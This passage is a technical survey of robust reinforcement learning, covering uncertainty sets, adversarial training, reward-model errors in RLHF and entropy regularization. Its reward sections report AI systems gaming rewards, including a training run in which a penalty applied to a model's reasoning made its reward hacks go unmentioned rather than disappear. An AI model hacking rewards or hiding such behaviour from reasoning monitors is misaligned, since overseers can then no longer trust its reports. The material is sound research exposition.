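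Chen and colleagues' 2021 theory generalizes this point. A policy's gap in an environment is the best achievable return there minus the policy's own return, so it is never negative. Suppose that the simulator offers $M$ equally likely environments, that the real system is one of them, and that some policy has a gap of at most $C$ in each. The argument then has three steps:

1. That policy's average gap is at most $C$.
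2. Domain randomization, solved exactly, finds the policy with the highest average return, so its average gap is also at most $C$.
3. Its $M$ gaps add up to at most $MC$, and since none is negative, no single gap can exceed $MC$.

With 20 environments and $C = 3$, the gap in the real system is at most 60, so an average objective implies a worst-case bound, though a weak one.

Chen and colleagues bound $C$ by constructing a policy that learns about its environment as it acts. For a task of $H$ steps, the gap grows no faster than $\sqrt{H}$, up to logarithmic factors, so the loss per step approaches zero as tasks get longer. If the environments differ clearly enough for the policy to distinguish them, the gap grows only with a power of $\log H$.

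As with learning over a long run, the policy must be able to recover from mistakes. Here, that means it can get from any state to any other within a bounded expected time in every environment. If it can't recover, for example because a robot breaks when it falls, the gap can grow in proportion to $H$. The policy also needs memory.

For a continuous range of parameters, the bound replaces $M$ with one divided by the probability of drawing an environment close to the real one. If 1 percent of draws are close, the factor is 100. Widening a range that already contains the real system lowers this probability and weakens the bound. The bound also requires the policy's return to vary smoothly near the real system. Otherwise, a large set of environments can again produce a gap proportional to $H$.

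All of this assumes that training finds the policy with the best average return. *On Globally Optimal Stochastic Policy Gradient Methods for Domain Randomized LQR Synthesis* (Nguyen-Le and Matni, 2026) proves that, for linear systems with a quadratic cost, gradient descent with suitable settings finds the policy with the lowest average cost if it samples new systems at every step. The average is also an unusually strict criterion in that problem. The cost is infinite for any system that the controller fails to stabilize, so a finite average requires stability for practically every system in the distribution.

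Neural networks that control nonlinear systems have no comparable guarantee. *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026), which transfers a policy directly from simulation to a cart with a pole, says that all known bounds on the transfer gap require a finite set of actions. Fujinami and colleagues' result is an exception, but it covers only linear systems. Engineers can still test a trained network on new samples from $\mu$ and calculate a confidence bound on its average return. That bound holds for the simulated distribution, so it applies to the real system only to the extent that $\mu$ represents that system.

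### An adversary that applies forces

Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, argue that nobody can list every parameter that might differ in deployment. They represent the differences as extra forces instead. Suppose a cart has a mass of 10 kg in the simulator and 12.5 kg in reality. Under a command of 50 N, the real cart accelerates as the simulated one would if something pushed back with 10 N. In general, a command $u$ on a cart of mass $m'$ instead of $m$ is equivalent to an extra force of

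$$w = u\left(\frac{m}{m'} - 1\right)$$

If commands never exceed 50 N, an adversary that can apply 10 N in either direction therefore covers every mass from about 8.3 to 12.5 kg. It also covers small pushes that no fixed mass could reproduce. It does not cover a delay, because if the motor carries out the previous command of −50 N when the policy has just output +50 N, the equivalent disturbance force is −100 N.

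The method trains two neural networks, a policy $\pi$ and an adversary $\nu$, with the objective

$$\max_{\pi}\min_{\nu}\; \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_t \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t, \bar a_t)\Bigr]$$

where $\bar a_t$ is the adversary's force. Training alternates between the two:

1. Hold the adversary fixed and train the policy for several rounds to raise the return.
2. Hold the policy fixed and train the adversary for several rounds to lower the return.
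3. Repeat until neither improves much, or until the training budget runs out.

Designers also decide where the forces act. Pinto and colleagues applied them to the foot of a one-legged hopping robot, to both feet of a walking robot, and to the centre of a pendulum on a cart. The force limit sets the degree of robustness. A limit of zero gives ordinary reinforcement learning, while a limit that is too high makes learning unstable or the task impossible.

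Both players see the state and act at the same time, so the adversary can choose a different force in every state but can't react to the current action. The implied uncertainty set is therefore rectangular by state. This model suits gusts and collisions, but it is too pessimistic for a fixed error in mass, because the equivalent force would have to follow the formula above at every step.

If the two players reached an exact equilibrium, the policy's return would be the minimum over all forces within the limit, but alternating training may never reach one. In the three-state example with $p$ between 0.3 and 0.8, suppose the policy starts by always taking action 1. The adversary's best response is to set $p$ to 0.3. The policy's best response is then to always take action 2, so the adversary moves $p$ to 0.8, and the policy returns to action 1. The two could repeat this cycle forever without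 finding the coin policy, which has the best guarantee. Smaller updates may dampen the cycle, but no theorem guarantees this for neural networks.

### Replaced and blended actions

*Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control* (Tessler, Efroni and Mannor, 2019) lets the adversary alter the policy's actions. It defines two criteria, each with a strength $\alpha$ between 0 and 1.

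In the *probabilistic* criterion, the policy's action $a$ goes through with probability $1-\alpha$, and otherwise the system carries out the adversary's action $\bar a$. The policy maximizes its return against the worst such adversary, so the next-state probabilities range over

$$(1-\alpha)\,P_0(\cdot \mid s,a) + \alpha\, P_0(\cdot \mid s,\bar a)$$

Every member of this set lies within a total variation distance of $\alpha$ from the nominal model, but the set is much smaller than the total variation ball because the adversary can only cause outcomes that some available action could cause. In the three-state example with $p = 0.8$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, the adversary swaps the actions one time in ten, which lowers the chance of reaching Good to 0.74 and the return of always taking action 1 to 3.51. With a total variation radius of 0.1 at Start, the chance can fall to 0.7 and the return to 3.32.

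The *noisy* criterion blends the two actions, executing $(1-\alpha)a + \alpha\bar a$ at every step. Suppose motor commands run from −1 to 1 and $\alpha$ is 0.1. A command of 1 can then become anything from 0.8 to 1, and a command of 0 anything from −0.1 to 0.1. This range covers a motor that is up to 20 percent too weak. It covers a motor that is 2 percent too strong, the error that could destabilize Doyle's controller, only for commands of magnitude up to about 0.83.

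Tessler and colleagues relate the probabilistic criterion to abrupt events such as a sudden push, and the noisy criterion to a constant interfering force. Under the probabilistic criterion, the two players' actions never combine within a step, so neither player gains by randomizing and some optimal policy is deterministic. The best policy may have to randomize under the noisy criterion, because the effect of each player's action depends on the other's.

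For the probabilistic criterion, Tessler and colleagues prove that training converges if each round computes the exact best policy against the current adversary, then shifts the adversary a fraction $\eta$ of the way towards its most harmful response. Each round multiplies the error by at most $1-\eta+\gamma\eta$, which is 0.99 when $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\eta = 0.1$. A neural network trained by gradient descent only approximates the best policy, so the theorem does not guarantee that its training converges.

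### Worst-case next states

Applying forces or altering actions during training interferes with the running system, which is undesirable on real hardware. Queeney and colleagues avoid this by changing only the recorded outcomes. Their uncertainty set contains every model within a given optimal transport cost $\epsilon$ of the nominal one. Optimal transport cost generalizes the Wasserstein distance by letting the designer choose the cost of moving probability from one next state to another.

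The objective is again the best worst-case return, with an optional limit on the worst-case safety cost. Under technical conditions, Queeney and colleagues prove that the search over models can become a search over next states:

1. Run the policy in the unmodified training environment and record each next state.
2. Look for a nearby state with a lower value, keeping the average cost of such moves within $\epsilon$. For a safety constraint, look for one with a higher expected cost.
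3. Update the value estimate as though the system had arrived there.

In the experiments, the cost depends on the percentage error in each component's predicted change. If every component changes by 10 percent more than predicted, the cost is 0.01, which makes an $\epsilon$ of 0.01 fairly easy to interpret. But if the model predicts that a component will not change, any movement in it has an infinite cost. This measure therefore suits errors in the size of a predicted change better than an unexpected push on a stationary part.

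The set is rectangular by state and action, so repeating the exact update converges to the policy's true worst-case values. In the neural version, Queeney and colleagues learn both the perturbations and the value function. If the search misses the worst next state, the estimated minimum is too high. The search may also select a state whose estimated value is low only because the estimate is wrong.

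A coherent risk measure has a similar effect by reweighting the outcomes. One common choice averages only the worst fraction of them. Suppose nine of ten sampled models predict a next state worth 10, and the other predicts one worth 2. The plain average is 9.2, while the average of the worst fifth is 6. This is also the lowest average an adversary could produce if it could make any outcome up to five times as likely but couldn't create an outcome that no sampled model predicts. RAMU, a method by Queeney and Benosman, uses coherent risk measures when it updates its value estimates. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) notes that RAMU has no formal safety guarantee.

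Engineers can also add worst-case next states after training. In *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Herremans, Anwar and Mercelis, 2026), a trained agent plans ahead with a learned model and shifts each predicted state towards lower value before it chooses an action. The designer can therefore set the radius of these shifts at deployment. The agent stops planning ahead where several learned models disagree too much. Without this rule, the method did worse than the original agent in one test. Herremans and colleagues acknowledge that the method has no formal guarantee, because the agent judges the shifted states by their ordinary values instead of their worst-case values.

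### Disturbances that nobody listed

A policy trained on many values of mass and friction has no guarantee against a disturbance outside those parameters, such as a sticking gear. *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (Kim and Sreenath, 2026) argues that methods which sample a finite number of models can miss the worst case even within the chosen parameters, because it may lie between the sampled models.

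They use a Kullback-Leibler set instead and compute its worst case through an equivalent formula with a single unknown number $\eta$:

$$\min_{P:\,\mathrm{KL}(P\|P_0)\le\epsilon}\mathbb{E}_P[V] \;=\; \max_{\eta>0}\left\{-\frac{1}{\eta}\log\mathbb{E}_{P_0}\bigl[e^{-\eta V}\bigr]-\frac{\epsilon}{\eta}\right\}$$

A neural network predicts $\eta$ for each state. Because the right-hand side is a maximum over $\eta$, a wrong prediction can make the estimate too low but not too high. For example, suppose a good outcome is worth 1 and has a nominal probability of 0.8, a bad outcome is worth 0, and the radius is 0.028. The true worst case is 0.70. The best $\eta$ is about 0.54, while a prediction of 1 would give 0.68 and a prediction of 0.25 would give 0.67. The estimate is sure not to be too high only if the expectation under $P_0$ is accurate, and in practice the method estimates that expectation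 from samples. A badly trained force adversary, by contrast, makes the estimate too high.

Kim and Sreenath draw those samples from simulators with different physical parameters, and give more weight to the simulators in which the policy does badly. Changing the weights fills gaps between the sampled models, but it can't add the sticking gear, because a Kullback-Leibler set excludes every outcome to which the nominal model gives zero probability.

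*Robust Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control Tasks with Uncertainty Set Regularization* (Zhang, Wang and Boedecker, 2022) uses the learned value function to shape the uncertainty set. The method samples a next state, calculates how strongly its value depends on each parameter of the transition model, and lets the more influential parameters vary more. In the paper's example, a particle moves towards a target, and friction can differ between the horizontal and vertical directions. At one point on the particle's path, the normalized sensitivities are 0.8 and 0.6, so the set is an ellipse with half-widths in the same ratio.

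The training step then subtracts a penalty from the value of each action, so it needs no separate search for the worst model. Zhang and colleagues prove that the exact calculation converges if $\gamma$ plus a term that depends on the size of the set and the model's sensitivity is at most 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, that term can be at most 0.01. *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Mukhopadhyay, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) uses a related penalty on the weights of the value function. Its guarantee also applies to an exact solution, but the version trained in the paper uses a standard gradient method.

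An ellipse based on sensitivity concentrates protection where errors would do the most harm. The real errors may not be larger there, and the engineers still have to choose the ellipse's overall size.

SPiDR, the method of As and colleagues, keeps domain randomization but makes it more cautious about safety. Averaging can hide a violation. If 90 percent of the simulated systems have an expected cost of 0.05 and the rest have 0.4, the average is 0.085, which meets a limit of 0.1 even though the real system may belong to the second group. SPiDR therefore adds a penalty wherever the simulated systems disagree:

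1. Sample a group of simulators with different parameters.
2. At every step, apply the same action from the same state in all of them.
3. Calculate the variance of each component of the next state across the group, and add these variances to get the disagreement $v(s,a)$.
4. Replace the safety cost $c(s,a)$ with $c(s,a) + \lambda v(s,a)$, and train with domain randomization as usual.

As and colleagues prove that a policy that meets the limit under the penalized cost also meets it in the real system, provided that the penalty is at least as large as a bound on the effect of the simulator's error. Checking this condition requires real data. Disagreement among simulators is also a poor measure of the effects they omit. If every simulator leaves out a cable that drags on the robot, they will all make the same wrong prediction, and the penalty will be zero for any value of $\lambda$.

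On a four-legged Unitree Go1 robot and a remote-controlled race car, plain domain randomization met the safety limit in simulation but exceeded it on the hardware, while SPiDR stayed within it. Simulator error was therefore large enough to cause violations on both machines, and SPiDR's disagreement measure captured enough of that error to keep the policies within the limit in these tasks. Each policy had ten trials on the Go1 and five on the car, too few to reveal rare failures.

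Another approach is to stop when the situation is unfamiliar. Goel, Pei and Wang (2026), in *Learning When to Stop*, study imitation learning, in which a policy copies an expert instead of maximizing a reward. They assume recordings of the expert's states and actions in the training environment, and of the expert's states alone in the new one. The method works as follows:

1. Find the candidate policies that agree with every recorded action of the expert, and choose one to act.
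2. Use the recordings from the new environment to select a small group of other candidates as validators.
3. Let the chosen policy act as long as every validator would take the same action, and stop at the first disagreement.

The new dynamics can differ from the old ones in any way, so this method needs no uncertainty set. Goel and colleagues guarantee that, with enough data, the policy rarely stops in the training environment and does almost as well as the expert in the new one until it stops. For a million candidate policies, their simplest bound requires about 2.1 million recordings from each environment to keep both the stopping rate and the relative loss below 10 percent with 95 percent confidence.

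The expert must also have operated in the new environment already, which rules out a first deployment or an unexpected fault. The guarantee covers only costs incurred before the policy stops. A warehouse robot can usually halt where it is, but a drone needs another controller to land it.

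## Disturbances in the reward

A policy can withstand every expected change in mass and friction and still do the wrong job because its reward is wrong.

Random noise in the reward does the least harm. If it averages zero for every state and action, it slows learning but doesn't change the expected returns or the best policy. A biased measurement does more harm. For example, if a robot's collision detector misses half of all collisions in dark aisles, the policy may learn to hurry there.

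Designers often combine several goals and may give one of them the wrong weight. A delivery robot's reward might be the number of parcels delivered minus $w$ times the wear on its motors, and the designers may not know whether $w$ should be 0.5 or 1.5. Designers may also reward something that usually, but not always, accompanies the real goal. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) cites a program that learned to score highly in a racing video game without completing the course.

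Some rewards come from a neural network trained to predict human judgements. Its errors are largest where it had few training examples, and a policy optimized for high scores tends to produce responses that the network overrates. The reward code may also compute something other than what the designers intended.

### Balls around a reward

The uncertainty set for the reward can be a ball, as it can for transition probabilities. Dam and colleagues treat the reward for each state and action as a probability distribution and let the adversary replace it with any other within a given radius. They find the lowest expected reward in this ball, then add the discounted worst-case value of the next state.

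Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the total variation radius is 0.1. The adversary can lower the average of a guaranteed reward of 0.5 to 0.45 by replacing it with 0 one time in ten. It can lower the average of a reward that is equally likely to be 0 or 1 to 0.4. The robust policy therefore chooses the guaranteed reward, although both have the same nominal average.

A coding error is harder to cover. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for reward hacking, or scoring well on a task without doing it as intended, was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the figures in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The run was small and did not contribute to any production model.

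During training, terms related to hacking became 61 percent less frequent in the reasoning. But solution features associated with hacking became 26 percent more common, and the share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. If the number of hacks also rose by 26 percent, unmentioned hacks became about four times as common. In a comparable run without access to the reasoning, the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the misplaced penalty caused the decline in mentions.

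A simplified version shows whether a ball would have helped. Suppose a shortcut earns 1 for passing the tests, minus a penalty of 1, but faulty code applies the penalty only if the reasoning mentions the shortcut:

| Behavior | Intended reward | Faulty reward |
|---|---|---|
| Honest solution | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Shortcut mentioned in the reasoning | 0 | 0 |
| Shortcut not mentioned | 0 | 1 |

The choice of distance measure determines whether a ball around the intended reward contains the faulty one. Both rewards are deterministic, so a Kullback-Leibler ball excludes the faulty reward at every finite radius. A total variation ball contains it only at a radius of 1, which admits every possible reward. A Wasserstein ball contains it once the radius reaches 1, the size of the penalty.

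Even the Wasserstein ball would not have prevented the problem. The training software uses the faulty reward, so it centres the ball on that reward. With a radius of 1, the ball contains the intended reward, but the adversary's worst choice is to subtract 1 from every reward. The three rewards become −0.4, −1 and 0, and the unmentioned shortcut is still the best choice. In general, an adversary that can lower every reward by $\rho$ lowers every policy's return by $\rho/(1-\gamma)$ and leaves their ranking unchanged.

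The result also depends on which inputs the engineers allow the reward to use. If they had considered only rewards based on the finished solution, no radius would have covered an error that depends on the reasoning.

A list containing just the two rewards in the table would have been enough to favor the honest solution, whose worst case is 0.6, over the unmentioned shortcut, whose worst case is 0. But someone would have had to think of the error to write that list, and would then probably have checked the code instead.

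### A linear program for a list of rewards

When the dynamics are known and the reward is one of $K$ candidates $r_1, \dots, r_K$, the max-min problem is easy to solve. Let $\mu(s,a)$ be the expected number of times a policy takes action $a$ in state $s$, with later times discounted. The policy's return is then

$$J(\pi; r) = \sum_{s,a} \mu(s,a)\, r(s,a)$$

where $r(s,a)$ is the expected reward for one step. This is linear in the reward. It is not linear in the dynamics, because the chance of following a path is the product of the transition probabilities along it.

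Engineers can therefore choose the frequencies $\mu$ directly. If $p_0$ is the distribution of starting states, the problem is

$$
\begin{aligned}
\max_{\mu,\, z} \quad & z \\
\text{subject to} \quad & z \le \sum_{s,a} \mu(s,a)\, r_i(s,a) && \text{for } i = 1, \dots, K \\
& \sum_{a} \mu(s',a) = p_0(s') + \gamma \sum_{s,a} P(s' \mid s,a)\, \mu(s,a) && \text{for every state } s' \\
& \mu(s,a) \ge 0 && \text{for every } s, a
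\end{aligned}
$$

The inequalities involving $z$ keep $z at or below the return under every candidate reward. The equations ensure that the visits to each state match the starts and arrivals there. The program is linear in $\mu$ and $z$, so standard software can solve it. With 1,000 states, 10 actions and 50 candidate rewards, it has 10,001 variables and 1,050 constraints, not counting the requirement that frequencies be nonnegative. The resulting policy takes action $a$ in state $s$ with probability $\mu(s,a)/\sum_{a'}\mu(s,a')$.

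The program does not require a rectangular set, because it compares whole returns instead of computing a separate worst case in each state. Grand-Clément shows that the method extends to any set of rewards defined by a finite number of linear inequalities.

An example in Grand-Clément's notes has one state and two actions. Under reward A, action 1 pays 1 and action 2 pays nothing. Under reward B, the payments are the other way round. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the constraints are

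$$z \le \mu_1, \qquad z \le \mu_2, \qquad \mu_1 + \mu_2 = 1 + 0.9(\mu_1 + \mu_2)$$

The equation gives $\mu_1 + \mu_2 = 10$. Adding the two inequalities gives $2z \le 10$, so no policy that ignores past rewards can guarantee more than 5. Choosing each action half the time gives $\mu_1 = \mu_2 = 5$ and achieves this bound, while always taking the same action guarantees nothing.

The guarantee also covers every weighted average of the candidates, because a linear function reaches its minimum over such averages at one of the candidates. For the delivery robot, the rewards for $w = 0.5$ and $w = 1.5$ cover every weight in between. Because wear is never negative, $w = 1.5$ is the worst case for every policy, so the engineers can solve the ordinary problem with that weight.

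The robust policy depends on the scale of each candidate reward. Suppose reward B gives 3 for action 2 instead of 1. The ranking of policies under B stays the same, but the constraint becomes $z \le 3\mu_2$, and the robust policy now takes action 1 three-quarters of the time. Engineers need to put the candidates on a common scale before comparing their returns, and they may not be able to determine that scale from the data.

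### Policies that observe the reward

The best guarantee of 5 assumes that the policy does not use the rewards it receives. If it can observe them, one coin toss is enough to tell A from B, as it was for a fixed $p$ of 0 or 1 in the three-state example. The policy then always takes the action that pays. Grand-Clément calculates its return as

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma} = 0.5 + 9 = 9.5$$

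which is close to the 10 that a policy could earn if it knew the reward from the start.

As with uncertain dynamics, the gain disappears if the set also includes the weighted averages of A and B, because both actions yield 0.5 under the reward halfway between A and B. Grand-Clément shows that the same holds for any convex set of rewards that is closed and bounded, whether or not it is rectangular.

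Adaptation also requires the policy to observe the true reward. If the training reward is only a stand-in for what people want, observing more of it does not correct the error.

### Uncertain rewards and dynamics together

The linear program fixes the transition probabilities. If these are uncertain too, the set generally has to be rectangular for the robust Bellman equation to give the right answer. Even that may not be enough when rewards depend on the next state, because the expected reward for one step then multiplies two uncertain quantities:

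$$\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, r(s,a,s')$$

Suppose a single unknown $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 is both the probability of a successful delivery and the payment for it. The expected reward is then $\lambda^2$. It is 0.25 at $\lambda = 0.5$, while the average of its values at $\lambda = 0$ and $\lambda = 1$ is 0.5. The possible pairs of expected reward and transition probability therefore form a curve, so a convex set of disturbances produces a non-convex set of pairs.

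Grand-Clément proves that it is NP-hard to find the worst-case return of a given policy in such problems. The proof uses the clique problem, which is to find the largest group of people in a network who all know one another. The process has one uncertain step. The adversary chooses the probability $x_j$ of moving to each person $j$, and the reward for arriving there is minus the total probability of the people $j$ knows. By a theorem of Motzkin and Straus, the lowest possible expected reward is

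$$-1 + \frac{1}{\omega}$$

where $\omega$ is the size of the largest such group. It is $-1/2$ if the largest group has two members and $-2/3$ if it has three, so anyone who could compute the worst case quickly could also find the size of the largest group quickly. The uncertainty set in the proof is convex and rectangular by state, so neither property removes the difficulty.

The difficulty disappears in two common cases. If the reward does not depend on the next state, the product does not arise, and the robust Bellman equation works for any closed, bounded and convex set that is rectangular by state. The equation also works if the adversary chooses rewards and transition probabilities independently of each other, and separately for every state and action. Dam and colleagues make both assumptions. Their planning method searches a tree of simulated futures, and its error in estimating the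 worst-case value shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of simulations, the same rate as without robustness.

An adversary that chooses the transitions and the reward independently is a poor model of some problems. If snow both slows a delivery robot and raises the value of a delivery, the adversary can combine the slow journey with the lower value of a fair-weather delivery, although the two never occur together.

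### Learned reward models

Developers commonly train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model is then trained to produce responses with high predicted rewards. According to *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (2025), the predicted reward keeps rising during this training, but agreement with human preferences typically improves only at first and often gets worse later.

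One can build an uncertainty set from the comparisons. In the usual model, the probability that a person prefers response 1 to response 2 is $1/(1+e^{-d})$, where $d$ is the difference between their rewards. If 8 of 10 people prefer response 1, the best estimate of $d$ is 1.4, but a 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −0.2 to 3.7, so response 2 could still be better. If 80 of 100 people prefer it, the interval narrows to between 0.9 and 1.9.

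People rarely judge the same pair 100 times, and a language model can produce far more responses than anyone can compare. Developers can instead train an ensemble, a group of reward models that differ in their training data or random starting values. Suppose two such models score three possible responses to a question:

| Response | Model 1 | Model 2 | Lower score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 3 | 3 |
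| B | 3 | 9 | 3 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 4 |

A simple rule is to train on the lower score, which favors C and guarantees a score of 4. This treats the models' errors as independent, since either model may be right about each response. If one model is right about all of them, the two models form a list of candidate rewards, and giving A and B equally often guarantees an average score of 6.

Neither method helps if all the reward models share an error. If people in the study preferred longer answers regardless of quality, every model trained on their choices would probably overrate length. The scores also need a common scale, because adding a constant to all of one model's scores doesn't change the choices it predicts but can change which model gives the lower score.

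RLHF usually deals with reward errors by limiting the policy instead. It maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}[U(\pi)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

where $U$ is the predicted reward, $\pi_0$ is the language model before this training, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The idea is that the reward model is most reliable for responses like those the original model produces. Penalties on the policy are also closely related to robustness against changes in the reward, as the next section explains.

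*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) compares the two approaches. A pessimistic reward model is meant to avoid overrating unfamiliar responses. The researchers trained policies on an ordinary and a pessimistic reward model, with and without the KL penalty, and measured how often their responses beat human-written ones. With the ordinary model, the policy trained without the penalty moved far from the original policy and performed poorly, while the one trained with it did much better. The paper concludes that the penalty is unnecessary with the pessimistic model.

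If that result holds more widely, pessimism has an advantage over a KL penalty, which discourages good and bad departures alike. However, pessimism can guard only against errors that the model's training exposes, so it would miss a preference for length that all the human judges shared.

### Heavy-tailed reward errors

Kwa and colleagues argue that a KL penalty can fail completely if the reward model occasionally makes enormous errors. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target.

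Kwa and colleagues write the predicted reward as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the true value of a response and $X$ is the error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding $t$ falls more slowly than every exponential $e^{-kt}$ as $t$ grows. They prove that, for any heavy-tailed reward, a policy can have an arbitrarily high expected predicted reward while its KL divergence from the original policy is arbitrarily close to zero.

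The construction works as follows:

1. Choose a very high score $t$.
2. Make responses that score above $t$ occur with probability $c/t$, and leave the relative frequencies of all other responses unchanged.
3. The average score rises by about $c$ or more, because the policy gains at least $t$ in a fraction $c/t$ of cases.
4. Increase $t$. The policy now cheats less often but gains more each time, and under a heavy tail the KL divergence shrinks towards zero.

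The table shows how far the policy diverges from the original when its average score rises by about 10 or more. The original policy's score exceeds $t$ with probability $e^{-t}$ in the light-tailed case and $e^{-\sqrt{t}}$ in the heavy-tailed case. The last column uses a different divergence, discussed below.

| $t$ | Share of responses that cheat | KL, light tail | KL, heavy tail | Rényi (order 2), heavy tail |
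|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 9.7 | 0.67 | 5.4 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 10.0 | 0.092 | 86 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 10.0 | 0.0099 | 977 |

In the last row of the table, 99.999 percent of responses have the same quality as before. The average true value has hardly changed, provided that $V$ itself has a light tail, yet the predicted reward has risen by at least about 10. A stronger KL penalty does not remove the problem, because raising $t$ makes the divergence even smaller.

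Kwa and colleagues prove that if $V$ and $X$ are independent and both have light tails, and $V$ has no upper limit, the average true value instead grows without limit as the penalty weakens. They find the same contrast between light and heavy tails, under slightly stronger conditions, when a system keeps only the responses that score above a threshold. If the error is heavy-tailed, an extreme score most likely comes from the error, so selection stops improving the true value.

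Kwa and colleagues then tested two open reward models on 30,000 random sequences of tokens, the word fragments that language models process, and on 16,000 sequences written by the model Llama 7B-chat. Most of the score distributions looked light-tailed, though one test with random sequences was ambiguous. The researchers also searched for sequences with unusually high scores. The best they found scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, but Llama was extremely unlikely to write it. Using it 1 percent of the time would raise the average score by only about 0.02, with a KL divergence of 13.35 from the original model.

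Catastrophic Goodhart was therefore not a practical threat for those models. Kwa and colleagues add that it may not occur even with heavy tails, because training may find a different policy that also scores highly. But the favorable theorem assumes that the error is independent of the true value, which they say seems false in practice. They conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain the success of RLHF.

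*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proposes replacing the KL divergence with a Rényi divergence of order $\alpha > 1$:

$$D_\alpha(P \,\|\, Q) = \frac{1}{\alpha - 1} \log \sum_x P(x)^{\alpha}\, Q(x)^{1-\alpha}$$

This divergence penalizes making a very rare response common much more heavily. In the last column of the table, the divergence rises as cheating becomes rarer and more extreme, so a fixed limit on it rules out the construction. The paper proves that such a limit bounds the predicted reward when its tail is sub-Weibull, meaning no heavier than $e^{-t^{\theta}}$ for some $\theta > 0$, up to constants. This includes the heavy tail in the table but not power laws such as $t^{-3}$. The theorem limits only how far the predicted reward can rise, so it does not guarantee that the true value improves.

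Capping the score is simpler and works however heavy the tail is. If scores must lie between 0 and 10, cheating in 0.1 percent of responses can raise the average by at most 0.01. However, a cap doesn't correct errors within the permitted range. In the simplified coding example, the faulty reward never exceeds 1, but the best policy still takes shortcuts without mentioning them.

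## Robustness from entropy regularization without a designed disturbance model

Every method so far requires someone to specify what may go wrong, whether as a radius, a parameter range, a force limit or a list of rewards. Maximum entropy reinforcement learning (MaxEnt RL) doesn't require this choice. It adds a bonus for random actions to the reward, and practitioners use it widely because it explores well. Researchers had also noticed that its policies often cope with disturbances. In *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, Eysenbach and Levine (2021) set out to prove that this robustness results from MaxEnt RL itself and to identify the disturbances it covers.

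### The MaxEnt objective

The entropy of a policy in state $s$ measures how unpredictable its action is:

$$\mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot \mid s)) = -\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\log \pi(a \mid s)$$

It is zero if the policy always takes the same action, and reaches its maximum, $\log A$, if all $A$ actions are equally likely. For a task of $T$ steps, MaxEnt RL maximizes

$$J_{\text{MaxEnt}}(\pi; p, r) = \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(s_t,a_t) + \alpha\,\mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t))\Bigr]$$

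where $p$ is the dynamics. The entropy coefficient $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus. With $\alpha = 0$ this is ordinary reinforcement learning.

In the three-state example, suppose a MaxEnt policy trains at $p = 0.8$ with $\gamma = 0.9$, and $p$ then falls to 0.3:

| $\alpha$ | Chance of taking action 1 | Return at $p = 0.8$ | Return at $p = 0.3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.6% | 3.78 | 1.43 |
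| 1 | 63% | 2.74 | 2.12 |
| 10 | 51% | 2.41 | 2.34 |

A small entropy coefficient gives almost no protection, while a large one brings the policy close to a coin flip, which has the best guarantee for this range. The algorithm does not model a fall in $p$. A large coefficient works in this example because the robust policy happens to be the most random one.

### The reward theorem

Eysenbach and Levine first consider an adversary that changes the reward from $r$ to $\tilde r$. Their analysis uses $\alpha = 1$, and the uncertainty set contains every $\tilde r$ for which

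$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Bigl[\sum_t \log \sum_{a'} e^{\,r(s_t,a') - \tilde r(s_t,a')}\Bigr] \le \varepsilon$$

Their theorem states that for some positive $\varepsilon$, a policy's worst-case return over this set equals its MaxEnt objective.

Their first example is a single choice between two actions, with rewards of 2 and 1. Let $\Delta(a) = r(a) - \tilde r(a)$ be the amount by which the adversary cuts the reward of action $a$. The set then requires $\log(e^{\Delta(1)} + e^{\Delta(2)}) \le \varepsilon$. The worst case follows from one chain of inequalities:

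$$\sum_a \pi(a)\Delta(a) + \mathcal{H}(\pi) = \sum_a \pi(a)\log\frac{e^{\Delta(a)}}{\pi(a)} \;\le\; \log\sum_a e^{\Delta(a)} \;\le\; \varepsilon$$

The middle step is Jensen's inequality, by which an average of logarithms is at most the logarithm of the average. The adversary can therefore cut the expected reward by at most $\varepsilon - \mathcal{H}(\pi)$. It achieves this by choosing $\Delta(a) = \varepsilon + \log \pi(a)$, so the worst-case return is

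$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] + \mathcal{H}(\pi) - \varepsilon$$

This differs from the printed theorem by $\varepsilon$. The proof replaces the limit on the adversary with a penalty and drops a constant. The constant doesn't affect which policy is best, so MaxEnt RL does solve this robust problem, but dropping the constant changes the guarantee. In the example, the best MaxEnt value is 2.31, although no policy can earn more than 2 under the original reward.

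The original reward has $\Delta = 0$ for both actions, so it belongs to the set only if $\varepsilon$ is at least $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. At $\varepsilon = 0$, where the printed equality is exact, every reward in the set pays more than the original for both actions. At $\varepsilon = \log 2$ the guarantees are:

| Policy | Nominal return | Entropy | Worst-case return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always action 1 | 2 | 0 | 1.31 |
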